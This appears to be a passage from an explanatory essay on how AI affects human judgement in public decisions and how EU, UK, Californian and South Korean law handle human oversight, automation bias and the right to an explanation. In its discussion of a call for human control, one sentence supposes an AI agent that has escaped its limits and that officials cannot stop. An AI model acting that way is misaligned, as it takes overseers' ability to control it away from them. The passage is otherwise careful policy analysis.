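Claimants, defendants and other people affected by decisions need a different argument, because the judgement at risk is someone else's. The philosopher John Danaher named their problem in his 2016 paper *The Threat of Algocracy*, using "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which computer algorithms organise and constrain decisions. Danaher concentrated on decisions whose basis people could not understand even if they saw everything, rather than on governments collecting and using data in secret.

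Applied to an official who supervises a scoring system, the argument is as follows:

1. Public authority is legitimate only if those who use it can give reasons to the people subject to it and answer for their mistakes.
2. Officials can give reasons for a decision only if they understand what counts for and against it.
3. An official who ratifies a score without being able to assess it can only report the score.
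4. The system cannot answer for the decision in the official's place.
5. So where officials only ratify scores, people are subject to power for which nobody properly answers.

DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from an American non-profit institute, illustrates the third premise with an imaginary clerk in a housing office. Each morning, the clerk gets a list of 200 applicants ranked by a tool, with a one-line reason beside each name. The clerk may change any placement, but cannot see what the ranking left out or how the tool produced the reasons. The clerk has 40 minutes for the whole list, or 12 seconds per applicant; spending five minutes on each would take nearly 17 hours. If the applicant in 140th place asks why they were ranked there, the clerk can only read out the one-line reason. Even a very experienced clerk could not exercise independent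 judgement under these conditions, so the argument does not depend on anyone having lost a skill.

The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me*, a policy paper on AI and American democracy, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to forecast whether defendants will reoffend. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute and the Technical University of Berlin found that it favours jail over bail for people awaiting trial, because it prioritises preventing new offences over avoiding unnecessary detention. Suppose a court detains defendants whose risk of reoffending is 20%. Four in five of them would not have reoffended. Legislators and judges can defend that trade-off in public or change it, but if they simply adopt a threshold chosen by a software supplier, nobody may ever have defended it.

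Another of the paper's examples fits the argument less well. Police in Florida repeatedly visited residents whom a predictive system had flagged as likely to commit crimes, and imposed large fines for things like overgrown grass. A former officer said that the policy was to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue". This abuse of power happened because somebody had decided to harass the people on the list, not because officers were passively ratifying a score, so greater skill in assessing the scores would not have prevented it. A lawsuit ended the programme in 2024.

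Defenders of automated decisions can reply that officials often give poor reasons too. The Stimson Center acknowledges that governments had secret decisions and impenetrable bureaucracies long before AI. People can also be wrong about their own reasons, as the volunteers at Lund University were when they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. It may seem unfair to expect better explanations from officials who use AI than from those who don't.

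But a stated reason is useful even if it does not describe the official's actual thinking because, unlike a bare score, it gives the claimant something to disprove. If an official says that the claimant's income was too high, for example, the claimant can disprove this with a payslip.

However, this answer also narrows the argument. A system could record that it refused a claim because the claimant's income exceeded £1,500 a month, and the claimant could contest that reason just as easily. A minister could answer for the system, much as they do for tax rules that computers apply. The argument therefore requires someone who can understand a challenge and change the result, but not a person to judge every case from the beginning.

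Affected people also have an interest in accurate decisions. Suppose officials working alone wrongly refuse 80 of every 1,000 valid claims, while a system wrongly refuses 30. If the law required officials to decide for themselves, 50 more people would lose money they were entitled to, and most of them would presumably care more about getting the money than about whether an official had reasoned unaided. The 30 people wrongly refused by the system would still need someone to appeal to. If a capable reviewer corrected half of these mistakes, 15 would remain, whereas a reviewer who always deferred to the same system would leave all 30. Accuracy is therefore a good reason to let a reliable system propose or even make many first decisions, but a poor reason to let it settle the appeals against them. Reviewers who see only appeals would still get little practice with ordinary claims, which is the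 difficulty Bainbridge described.

Danaher regarded accuracy as part of the threat. The better a system performs, the harder it becomes for an official to justify departing from it, and the less the official contributes. He compared algocracy with rule by experts, which the philosopher David Estlund had criticised because knowing better than other people does not give anyone the right to rule them. Danaher doubted that governments could fully solve the problem by keeping such systems out or by adding safeguards such as human review.

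### Citizens who can weigh claims

In a democracy, citizens have the final say over who governs them. They can choose well only if they can weigh claims about what the government has done and what its opponents would do instead. If AI makes citizens less able to weigh such claims, it weakens their control over the government, whether or not any official uses AI. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh made this argument in *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* (2022). Epistemic agency means a person's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. Coeckelbergh thought AI could reduce it through manipulation and by undermining people's trust in their own ability to know things.

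Furlanis and Cerovac (2025) explain in *Human-AI Political Symbiosis* why the loss of independent judgement is a particular concern for democracies. Damage to ordinary citizens' competence makes political decisions worse in a democracy, but does little to make them worse in an authoritarian state, where decisions do not depend on that competence. Drawing on Mill, they argue that good democratic government depends on its citizens' capacities and on how well its procedures organise their contributions. A country could therefore keep its elections and courts unchanged and still be governed worse because its citizens' capacities had declined.

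They describe four ways AI can do this damage. It can fill the internet with persuasive false content and produce realistic fake videos. People may come to rely uncritically on its summaries and ignore other credible sources. Whoever controls the AI can then exploit that reliance to change people's political opinions. False content and fake videos mainly make a citizen's task harder, and even people with excellent judgement would struggle with it. Uncritical reliance is closer to the problem of the supervisor who stops checking.

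The Stimson Center combines this argument with the one about accountable power. It argues that AI is democratically legitimate only if two conditions are met. First, identifiable people must have authority over decisions made with AI, and those decisions must be open to challenge. Second, schools must teach people to use AI without surrendering their judgement. Neither condition would achieve much alone, because a right to contest decisions is of little use to citizens who cannot tell when to use it, and critical citizens cannot do much if no official can answer them.

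One objection is that citizens have never been very well informed. Few people read a national budget, and most have always relied on parties, newspapers and friends to tell them what is in it. AI may leave them better informed, because someone who would never open a 300-page budget can now ask what it means for their town and follow up. The Stimson Center itself praises Taiwan for using an online platform for public debates on policy, and Estonia for giving people access to nearly all government documents.

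Furlanis and Cerovac accept much of this. They doubt that education, self-regulation by companies and government regulation will be enough, and argue for more technology rather than less. In what they call weak symbiosis, citizens use AI as a tool for particular democratic purposes, such as sorting through unreliable information. In strong symbiosis, people and AI depend on each other for democracy to survive. Weak symbiosis is the more attractive proposal because citizens sometimes have to decide how far to regulate AI companies. If they could not form political views without those companies' products, they would be like a supervisor with no independent way to check the system.

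The old shortcuts also had an advantage that a popular chatbot may lack. Newspapers and parties compete, and each has an interest in exposing the others' mistakes. A reader who trusts a bad newspaper may hear the opposite view from a neighbour who reads a different one. If both ask the same chatbot, it may give them the same wrong answer.

A more worrying objection is that governments have their own interest in what citizens believe. A state that claims to protect people's political judgement might start deciding which sources they should trust. This is a strong reason not to regulate the content of political opinions. Governments can require companies to disclose who paid for a message, or fund schools that teach pupils to question AI, without telling anyone what to conclude. But schools can also indoctrinate, so courts and a free press need to monitor even these measures.

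In the United States, opponents of federal AI safeguards often argue that such rules would help China win the race for technological supremacy. The Stimson Center replies that winning also means preserving accountable government and human skills. This will not persuade anyone who believes that the country with the weaker AI will be at the mercy of the other. A more convincing reply would be that teaching pupils to question AI, or naming the official responsible for a decision, does little to slow the development of better models.

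### When everyone takes the same advice

The remaining argument applies even if every member of a group gains from following AI. A group can correct some of its members' mistakes if they do not all make the same ones, but people who follow the same system do. So a group can become less accurate when it adopts a system that makes each member more accurate.

Suppose three reviewers decide cases by majority vote. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are. If *p* is the chance that one reviewer is right, the chance that the majority is right is:

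p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three reviewers judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the general principle in 1785. Now suppose all three start to follow an AI system that is right 85% of the time. Each reviewer improves by five percentage points, but they now always agree, so nobody can outvote a mistake and the group is right only 85% of the time. In 1,000 cases, it makes about 46 more mistakes than before.

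The result depends on how good the system is:

| How the group decides | Correct decisions in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 800 |
| Majority of three independent reviewers | 896 |
| All three follow a system that is right 85% of the time | 850 |
| Majority of two independent reviewers and that system | 912 |
| All three follow a system that is right 95% of the time | 950 |
| Majority of two independent reviewers and that better system | 944 |
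| Majority of seven independent reviewers | 967 |

A system that is right 95% of the time is easily more accurate than the three independent reviewers. It is also slightly more accurate alone than in a majority vote with two reviewers. Seven independent reviewers would be more accurate than the system, but few organisations can afford seven people for each case. As systems improve, independent human votes therefore become less useful for getting the right answer, at least on questions that have one.

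Real reviewers are also less independent than this example assumes, since they often have the same training and see the same misleading evidence. Suppose that 15% of cases mislead every reviewer, and that each reviewer is still right 80% of the time overall. Their majority would then be right only about 84% of the time, slightly less often than the weaker AI system. An organisation that defends its reviewers' independence on grounds of accuracy should first check whether they make different mistakes.

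Shared mistakes can do harm even when they are rare, because they fall on the same people. If three employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 8 of every 1,000 qualified applicants are rejected by all three. If the employers all switch to one system that wrongly rejects just 5%, the total number of wrong rejections falls from 600 to 150, but 50 applicants are now rejected by all three, more than six times as many as before. Average accuracy alone is therefore not enough to judge whether the switch is an improvement.

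The best objection to this argument is that it supports variety, which need not come from people. Three AI systems that were each right 85% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would reach a correct majority about 94% of the time, more often than the three human reviewers. The objection is correct in principle, but systems that learned from similar data may fail on the same cases, and somebody would have to check for this by comparing their answers with the facts. On questions of value, such as which applicants most deserve a council flat, there may be no agreed facts to compare them with. The argument from shared errors is therefore a good reason to avoid depending on a single system, but only sometimes a reason to prefer human judgement.

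### Why private choices can need public rules

The three reviewers also show why people may fail to prevent a harm that none of them wants. Once all three follow the weaker system, each might notice that the group has become less accurate. But a reviewer who goes back to judging alone falls from 85% to 80% accuracy, and the group does not improve, because the other two still outvote them with the system's answer. The group improves only if two reviewers change together, which would make it right 91.2% of the time. Individual good sense could not bring about that joint change, but a rule could.

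Employers can face a similar problem. If a law firm has its junior lawyers practise without AI, it pays for their slower work, and a rival can hire them once they are skilled. Each firm therefore does best by leaving the training to others. If every firm does this, the profession may run short of people who can check the AI, including future judges. Clients and defendants would suffer, but they have no say in how much firms spend on training.

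Most people who use AI presumably chose to, but agreeing to use a chatbot is not the same as agreeing to live in a society where nearly everyone relies on the same few systems. UN Secretary-General António Guterres may have had this partly in mind when he complained, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, of an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent". Individuals can't give or withhold consent to everyone else's choices, so the nearest substitute in a democracy is a public decision by elected representatives.

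Losses that build up slowly are also easy to ignore. The Stimson Center notes that stricter nuclear regulation followed the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. It expects the damage from AI to build up unnoticed instead, as risks did before the 2008 financial crisis. A government that waits for an unmistakable disaster might act too late. But slow harm leaves time to collect evidence, which is a reason to start measuring people's unaided skills now, before deciding on more costly rules.

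None of this shows that a particular rule would do more good than harm. Many harms that spread across private choices are small. Rules can also make advice slower or more expensive, which matters most to people who cannot afford a lawyer or a private doctor. A rule that made three officials review every benefit claim separately might improve decisions but leave claimants waiting months for their money.

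### How public bodies and figures state the concern

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), one of the more cautious official assessments, describes the effects of reduced autonomy on society as a whole as highly speculative. That caution applies most to the argument about citizens, because nobody has shown that AI has made a whole electorate worse at weighing claims. It applies less to the argument about accountable power, because the housing clerk with 12 seconds per applicant can't give proper reasons today, whatever the long-term effects on society.

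The European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its independent ethics group take a more urgent view. In a joint statement published on 16 November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they argue that individuals, organisations and societies are becoming more dependent on AI, and that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". They say lower-risk applications may advance faster, while uses that are high-risk, highly automated or difficult to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards.

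It is also useful to ask how hard a loss of judgement would be to reverse. A hospital can switch off an AI system in an afternoon, but once the last doctors who learned to work without one have retired, replacing their skills takes much longer. The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them. A regulator that had to rely on a company's own account of its system would be in a similar position to an official who can only report a score.

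The advisers' summary ends with a call to safeguard "human agency" alongside security, fundamental rights and democratic accountability. DG Humana asks whose agency this protects: the operator's, the overseer's or that of the person whose case the system affects. A rule can easily help one and not the others. For example, the right to change any placement on the list gives the housing clerk some formal power but gives applicants no way to put their case.

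In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to a Vatican meeting on AI on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV (2026) said that someone whose name goes onto a list of suspects or into a border-control database risks being reduced to a piece of data. He said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must therefore always remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" (English wording quoted by Silverman (2026) in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). The housing clerk's review would fail this standard because the clerk lacks the information and time to make it effective. Leo XIV also opposed giving AI systems legal personality, because this could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing a faceless entity. His objection is close to the premise that a system cannot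 answer for a decision in an official's place.

The pope has also expressed concern about users' own judgement. In December 2025, he said that AI affects critical thinking, discernment and learning, according to Catholic News Agency's *How can AI serve the common good and not just the powerful?* (2025). In August 2026, he told scholars of public administration that adopting AI more slowly at times need not mean opposing progress (Leo XIV, *Audience with members of the “Institut International des Sciences Administratives”*, 2026).

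He bases these views on a religious understanding of the person, but people who reject it can reach similar conclusions. Humanists International's *Humanists warn EU of AI monopolies, urge public ownership and human control* (2026) reports that the organisation's representative, the ethicist Dorothea Winter, warned the Commission in June of "economic and epistemic dependency" on foreign technology companies. She called for a stronger right to human review of AI decisions.

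Politicians often express a related but different concern. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. A country's people could be able to shut down every AI system while its officials still signed whatever the systems recommended. Conversely, officials with excellent judgement about benefit claims might be unable to stop an AI agent that had escaped its limits. Governments need to address both problems, and a rule written for one may do little about the other.

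Leo XIV told the October meeting that people already know many of the ethical principles that should guide AI. He saw a more urgent need for institutions to put them into practice, with shared standards, independent supervision and remedies for harm. The Ethics Advice Mechanism likewise puts much of its emphasis on implementing and enforcing existing European Union laws, above all the AI Act.

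## What the law requires

To protect human judgement, European lawmakers have given people rights over decisions about them, placed duties on the organisations that build and use AI systems, and banned some kinds of manipulation. Most of the rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The duties and the ban come from the AI Act of 2024, which also adds a right to an explanation.

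The AI Act distinguishes between providers, which develop an AI system or put it on the market, and deployers, which use it under their own authority. If a company sells a benefits office a system for assessing claims, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. Providers and deployers have their heaviest duties when an AI system is high-risk, meaning that it has a listed sensitive use, such as hiring or credit, or is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

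### From ethics guidelines to the AI Act

In April 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group listed respect for human autonomy first among its four principles, and human agency and oversight first among its seven practical requirements. It described oversight as having a human in the loop, on the loop or in command. It acknowledged that human intervention in every decision was often neither possible nor desirable, and asked for more testing and stricter governance where people could exercise less oversight. The guidelines were voluntary, but the later law uses much of their vocabulary.

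In *Human Control over Automation*, Koulu (2020) objected that EU policy documents ignored decades of research on how poorly people control automated systems. She warned that a law built on false beliefs about human control might fail the people it was meant to protect. She also thought the mistake would be hard to correct, because once human oversight defines people's legal rights and duties, it becomes difficult to question whether that oversight works.

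The Commission's draft of the AI Act, published a year later, partly met this objection by naming automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) finds little in the Act's legislative history to explain this choice, but quotes a warning by the European Parliament that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement. Parliament noted that putting a human in the loop is not always feasible, and that people who give AI more than a supporting role miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. It called for meaningful human oversight, with appropriate training, and for systems that are safe by design.

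The Act's article on human oversight mentions automation bias but not the practice officers miss when they rely on recommendations. It therefore deals more directly with an officer who accepts a wrong recommendation than with an officer who has accepted recommendations for ten years and can no longer tell when they are wrong.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job would normally qualify. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In many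 cases, Article 22 therefore guarantees only that a human will review the decision on request.

In guidance from 2018, European data protection authorities said that a token gesture, such as having an employee sign each result, is not enough to stop a decision from counting as "solely" automated. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. A loan applicant whom a bank had turned down asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the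 bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the agency would say it had made no decision and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, this test can apply even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a deployer could meet all the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. For example, a benefits office might have trained staff and a working override button, while its officers decide nearly every claim by the score.

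It can be hard to tell when officers are merely ratifying a system's scores, because officers who read every file may agree with an accurate system just as often. A test based only on agreement rates would treat both groups alike, although only the officers who read the files give claimants a proper hearing.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that Steptoe expected to alter the EU's approach to automated decisions significantly (*The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection*). Under the proposal, a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a human could make the decision. In March 2026, the digital rights network EDRi reported that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, and welcomed this (*Assessment of the first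 draft*, 2026). The member states settled their position on the whole package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Council will next negotiate with the other EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 remains in force until they agree on a new one.

### The right to an explanation

People can already ask for some explanation under the GDPR. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

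Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output, including decisions made by a person. It applies to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, except for safety systems in infrastructure such as roads and water supply. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

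Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, an applicant whom a manager rejected after seeing an AI ranking could ask how the ranking influenced the decision. This may encourage managers to think about the answer before they decide. But Article 86 does not entitle the applicant to a new decision, or to one that a person made independently. An applicant who thinks the decision was wrong still has to challenge it under other laws.

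### What providers must make possible

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and the degree of automation. A provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both.

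The article then lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | What this might mean in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and notice faults | Know that the system often misreads income from self-employment |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Remember that a plausible estimate may still be wrong |
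| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a risk score of 70 does not mean a 70% chance of fraud |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve a claim that the system recommended refusing |
| (e) | Intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt | Stop all automatic refusals after a faulty update |

These points correspond fairly well to the parts of independent judgement. Points (a) and (c) concern the ability to assess advice, and point (d) concerns the freedom to act on that assessment. But Article 14 does not require overseers to form their own view before they see the system's output. It also does not require a person to approve every decision, so in some uses a deployer could probably comply by having someone monitor the system as it runs.

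Point (d) is also weaker than it looks. The provider can add an override button but has little influence over what happens to an employee who presses it. A doctor who fears being labelled an overprescriber for departing from a system's advice has good reason not to override it, even when the system provides the option that point (d) requires.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose two officers would each confirm 20% of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 4%. But if they looked at the same blurred photograph, with the same name already on the screen, they might make the same mistakes, and the figure could be as high as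 20%. The word "separately" therefore matters, but the article does not specify whether the second officer may know the first one's decision.

EU or national lawmakers can also waive the two-person rule for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, and the people they wrongly identify may lose their liberty.

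### What deployers must do

Under Article 26, as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. In the listed sensitive uses, deployers must also tell people that the system is helping to make decisions about them.

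The reference to authority and support is valuable because it concerns the organisation as well as the individual. A junior caseworker who needs a manager's permission to depart from a score arguably lacks the necessary authority. If deskilling leaves caseworkers unable to assess claims, their employer may also no longer meet the competence requirement. However, Article 26 does not expressly require employers to test whether staff can still do the work without the system.

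The EU AI Act sets no minimum time for each case, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A housing office that gave its clerks 12 seconds per applicant might therefore argue that it had organised its resources efficiently. A regulator could reply that the office was not properly supporting its clerks if it denied them the time to read a file.

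Article 4, on AI literacy, applies well beyond high-risk systems. It originally required all providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of literacy, and specified that nobody has to guarantee any individual's level. The legislators explained that the stricter duty burdened smaller companies and did not suit every organisation. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the result as an obligation of means, which is still more than a voluntary scheme. A company would breach it by doing nothing, though not necessarily by providing training that failed.

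*AI literacy*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the Act's definition of the term, which covers the understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to recognise its opportunities, risks and possible harms. That understanding is different from skill in the job itself. An officer could explain why AI systems make mistakes and still be unable to tell whether a claimant qualifies for a disability benefit.

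### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act protects authenticity more directly than the oversight rules do. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques when these appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, materially distort their behaviour, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The legislators say in the preamble that manipulation can subvert people's autonomy and free choices.

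A chatbot that posed as a worried relative and persuaded a pensioner to transfer her savings would be a clear case. The biased writing assistant that Jakesch and colleagues tested is harder to classify, because it is hard to see how becoming slightly more favourable to social media significantly harmed anyone. Small shifts in many people's opinions could matter in an election, but a regulator would still have to identify the harm and link it to the technique.

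The requirement of significant harm excludes ordinary advertising, which also tries to change what people decide, and most gradual effects on users from the ban. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to settle every quarrel because it is convenient may lose confidence in their own judgement, even if the chatbot never deceives them.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The Commission had wanted to link the new dates to the availability of standards and other support, but the legislators chose fixed dates.

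| Rule | Date from which it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, in its weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
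| Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Affected people will probably get little use out of Article 86 before then.

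Older systems could remain outside the high-risk rules for much longer. If a provider first puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The legislators explain that the provider may keep selling new units of an unchanged model. A private employer could therefore buy a recruitment system in 2029 and have no duty under the Act to appoint a competent overseer if the provider first sold the same model in 2026. Frequent updates may limit this exception, but they also give providers a reason to argue that each update is minor.

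The requirements for regulated products may change again. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws give enough protection to justify limiting some of the Act's duties, which may include human oversight. The Omnibus does not allow these limits to reduce the overall level of protection.

### What it means to remain aware of a bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias, in this case automation bias. They doubt the provision will do much to reduce this bias, because providers only have to enable overseers to remain aware of it. A provider might conclude that a paragraph in the user manual is enough. People can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong recommendation, just as people who know about optical illusions still see them.

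Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 14 more strictly. Because it requires oversight to be effective, they think providers should have to take measures that actually make over-reliance less likely. This is a reasonable reading of the article as a whole, but a provider could reply that the legislators could have required less bias and instead chose the word "aware".

The duty also falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer determines how many cases an officer handles, how tired the officer is by the end of a shift, and whether anyone praises them for finding a mistake. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, although Laux and Ruschemeier think that its requirements on competence, training and support should cover it. If courts disagree, a provider could comply fully while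 deployers create the conditions in which people stop checking.

Proving a breach may be the greatest difficulty. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single mistake does not establish that someone over-relied on a system. Researchers detect automation bias through many decisions and controlled comparisons, which would be slow and expensive in a lawsuit. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the information given to overseers and the timestamps on their decisions. Hundreds of approvals a few seconds apart would be fairly good evidence that nobody had read the files. But Article 26 generally requires deployers to keep a system's logs for only six months, and some people may not discover until later that they have a reason to complain.

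People may also disagree about whether an overseer should have objected to a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which the provider of a hiring system treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate (30%) is 75% of the men's (40%), so the result fails the provider's test. But one more interview for a woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer might reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong. EU discrimination law does not adopt the provider's threshold either. When the right decision is unclear, it is hard to prove that automation bias stopped the overseer from objecting.

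The Act does not mention the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have preferred to tolerate human error as long as people made the decisions, which would put human autonomy above accuracy. They also point out that other people bear the consequences of these errors. If an officer rejects the system's correct advice and refuses a valid claim, the claimant does not benefit from the officer's independence.

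Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to the latest research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. The law presumes that a provider following a harmonised standard meets the requirements it covers, so many providers are likely to treat the standard as the rule. The European standards bodies have been drafting a standard that covers human oversight, record-keeping and transparency. The legislators cited delays to standards when they passed the Omnibus in July 2026, and told the Commission to have support ready in time for the new dates.

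A reference to current research would keep the standard from becoming outdated, but it would not always give providers clear guidance. Experiments conflict on the effects of time pressure and accountability, for example, and a provider could select the results that suited its product. Testing the system with the people who will oversee it would be more useful. Laux and Ruschemeier call this a possible "gold standard" but doubt that lawmakers would accept the cost for every high-risk system.

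Some systems may avoid these requirements altogether. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that a system in a sensitive field is not high-risk, for instance because it only checks a completed human assessment and is not meant to replace or influence it without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer to such a system whatever its purpose, and that no authority reviews the provider's decision beforehand. But the exception never applies to systems that profile individuals, so most systems that score job applicants or borrowers would remain high-risk.

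### Rules outside the EU

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and includes many non-EU countries, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 7 requires the countries that join to respect human dignity and individual autonomy throughout the life of AI systems. Another provision calls for them to protect people's ability to form opinions freely as part of protecting democracy. The convention addresses the concern about citizens more directly than the AI Act's oversight rules do. But each country chooses its own measures, and the convention binds only those that ratify it.

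The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has given organisations more freedom to automate significant decisions, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This puts into statute the idea that a signature alone is not meaningful involvement, although ministers can make regulations about what counts.

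Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights takes a demanding view of meaningful human involvement in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026) quotes the committee's view that having someone in the loop is not enough by itself. The committee thinks the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission, practical power and enough time to act on that view. Together, these conditions come close to a legal definition of independent judgement.

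The committee has recommended that the government introduce a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, but none of its proposals is yet law. It says large technology companies can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks. Laux and Ruschemeier, by contrast, worry that EU law requires too little of deployers. Both concerns can be valid, because a small council can't find out why a system fails on certain claims, but it can decide how many claims each officer reviews.

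Under rules that California's privacy regulator completed in September 2025, a person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets these conditions, the business must give people notice and, in many cases, a chance to opt out. Businesses that already use such systems for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The housing clerk who could change any placement would have the necessary authority, but would fail the test because they did no real analysis. The rules also give businesses a reason to exaggerate how carefully their staff review each case, since human involvement exempts them from the notice and opt-out requirements.

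South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, follows the European model more closely. It requires businesses that provide "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care and lending, to arrange human supervision and plan how to explain results. The government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

### Users outside these duties

Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that only 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. An employee who uses an ordinary chatbot to draft reports benefits from the literacy duty, but their employer does not have to assign anyone to oversee the chatbot or check whether the employee is losing skill.

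People who use AI privately have even less protection. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI in a personal, non-professional activity. This is sensible, since few people would want a legal duty to keep logs of their own conversations. But it also leaves nobody with the deployer's duty to provide training, support or a competent overseer. The literacy duty does not help either, because it covers an organisation's staff and others who operate AI on its behalf, not its customers.

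Whether the EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk can depend more on the system's intended purpose than on how people use it. The Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to influence how people vote. A general chatbot does not fall into that category merely because a user asks it which party to choose, although the user may follow its answer just as readily.

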